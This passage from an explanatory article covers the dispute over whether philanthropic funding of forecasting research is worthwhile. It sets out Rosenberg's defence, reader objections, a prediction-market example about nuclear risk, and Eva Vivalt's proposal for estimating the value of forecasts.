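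Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notice, so the closure isn't evidence that it had found forecasting useless. The closure may also set a stricter test for forecasting projects, which will now presumably have to look better than other ways of spending the same AI budget. Coefficient Giving also said that its own grant-makers often put probabilities on what a grant will achieve and use the results to refine their judgement, but these forecasts are about the outcomes of particular grants, which the grant-makers can check.

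#### Rosenberg's reply

Rosenberg began his reply by disclosing that he was the institute's co-founder and chief executive. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was also a major funder of the institute. Besides the $6.3 million, it reported granting $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts.

He conceded that forecasting research still had many flaws and that its effects had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". Experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's progress, and he wanted to identify the people whose forecasts deserve trust. Researchers also had trouble matching conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. He was unsure whether the work would have enough effect in the future.

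He defended forecasting research by comparing it with think tanks and with organisations that publish data for everybody, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. Governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thought it reasonable to spend a small part of that on learning whose expectations are accurate. For instance, economists who expect modest effects from AI have great influence on policy, but some AI researchers think they are badly mistaken. If both groups write down their forecasts, later governments will be able to see whom to believe. He also expected AI systems to make forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and to help find cruxes because they can produce huge numbers of conditional forecasts without getting bored.

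The essay's author answered that it is difficult to convince someone whose job depends on not being convinced, and that people paid to work on forecasting should assume that they overrate it. This is a fair reason to question Rosenberg's judgement, but it doesn't show that any of his examples is false. The author mentioned his own ranking to show that he was arguing against his own interest, since he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful.

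Another reader objected that the reply would be nearly empty without its AI examples, and that people in the field kept telling one another the field was important. Rosenberg accepted that funders should judge his institute alongside other AI projects, and that it was not enough to say a forecast had informed a policy. Because much of the evidence is confidential, the institute mainly shows it to its funders and lets them assess its value. The funders can check far more than the public can, but they are judging grants they chose to make.

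A commenter had already made this complaint under *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, the announcement of the forecasting programme, calling the visible benefits of two funded platforms underwhelming for their cost. The commenter allowed that private influence on decision-makers might make up for it, but doubted that it did.

#### Decisions that people did report

The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. A commenter there said he used prediction markets every week and had used the odds of nuclear war to set thresholds for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. The essay's author found this interesting but did not change his mind.

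This is a better record than most, because the commenter named the probability, the action and the rule connecting them. One technical objection to it is that people who bet on a disaster cannot collect if the disaster destroys the market, so the market's price will be too low. Suppose there is a 4% chance that somebody will use a nuclear weapon, and in a quarter of those cases nobody is left to pay out. Bets on "yes" then pay in 3 cases out of 100 and bets on "no" in 96, which makes the fair price about 3%. Someone using the price to decide whether to evacuate would need to adjust it back up to 4%. A price for human extinction would be worthless, because a bet on "yes" could never pay.

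Another LessWrong commenter agreed with much of the criticism but defended some of the work that underlies explicit risk models. This person was more enthusiastic about Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations, which produced Carlsmith's report, than about asking many people for quick probabilities. They thought the investigations were valuable mainly for introducing new frameworks. This is the argument for maps applied to spending, and the commenter had changed jobs or projects because of it, but did not name a grant or policy that a framework had changed.

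Forecasts may matter most for career choices. Rosenberg wrote that predictions about when advanced AI will arrive have had major effects on what people decide to work on, and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours bases some of its advice on them. People rarely publish their reasons for taking a job, so a survey of AI safety researchers would be a better way to look for this influence than a search of official documents. The survey would have to separate the effect of a model like Carlsmith's from the effect of the arguments it summarises, which people can find elsewhere without any percentages.

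Eva Vivalt, who is involved with a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, proposed a way to estimate the benefit of forecasts without publishing confidential details. Researchers could pool the private cases they know about, then ask what share of each organisation's spending the forecasts informed and how much difference they made. If an organisation spends $1 billion a year, uses forecasts for programmes that make up 2% of that spending, and those programmes become 5% more effective as a result, the benefit would be worth about $1 million a year.

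The essay's author distrusted calculations that multiply a small percentage by a large sum, because people estimate small percentages badly. Vivalt replied that she meant a share of the budget that an organisation could track, not a guessed probability. Her reply holds for the 2% but not for the 5%, because nobody can observe how the same programmes would have turned out without the forecasts. A randomised trial could measure the difference by giving forecasts to some decision-makers and not to others. Vivalt knew of no such trial apart from one she was working on herself.
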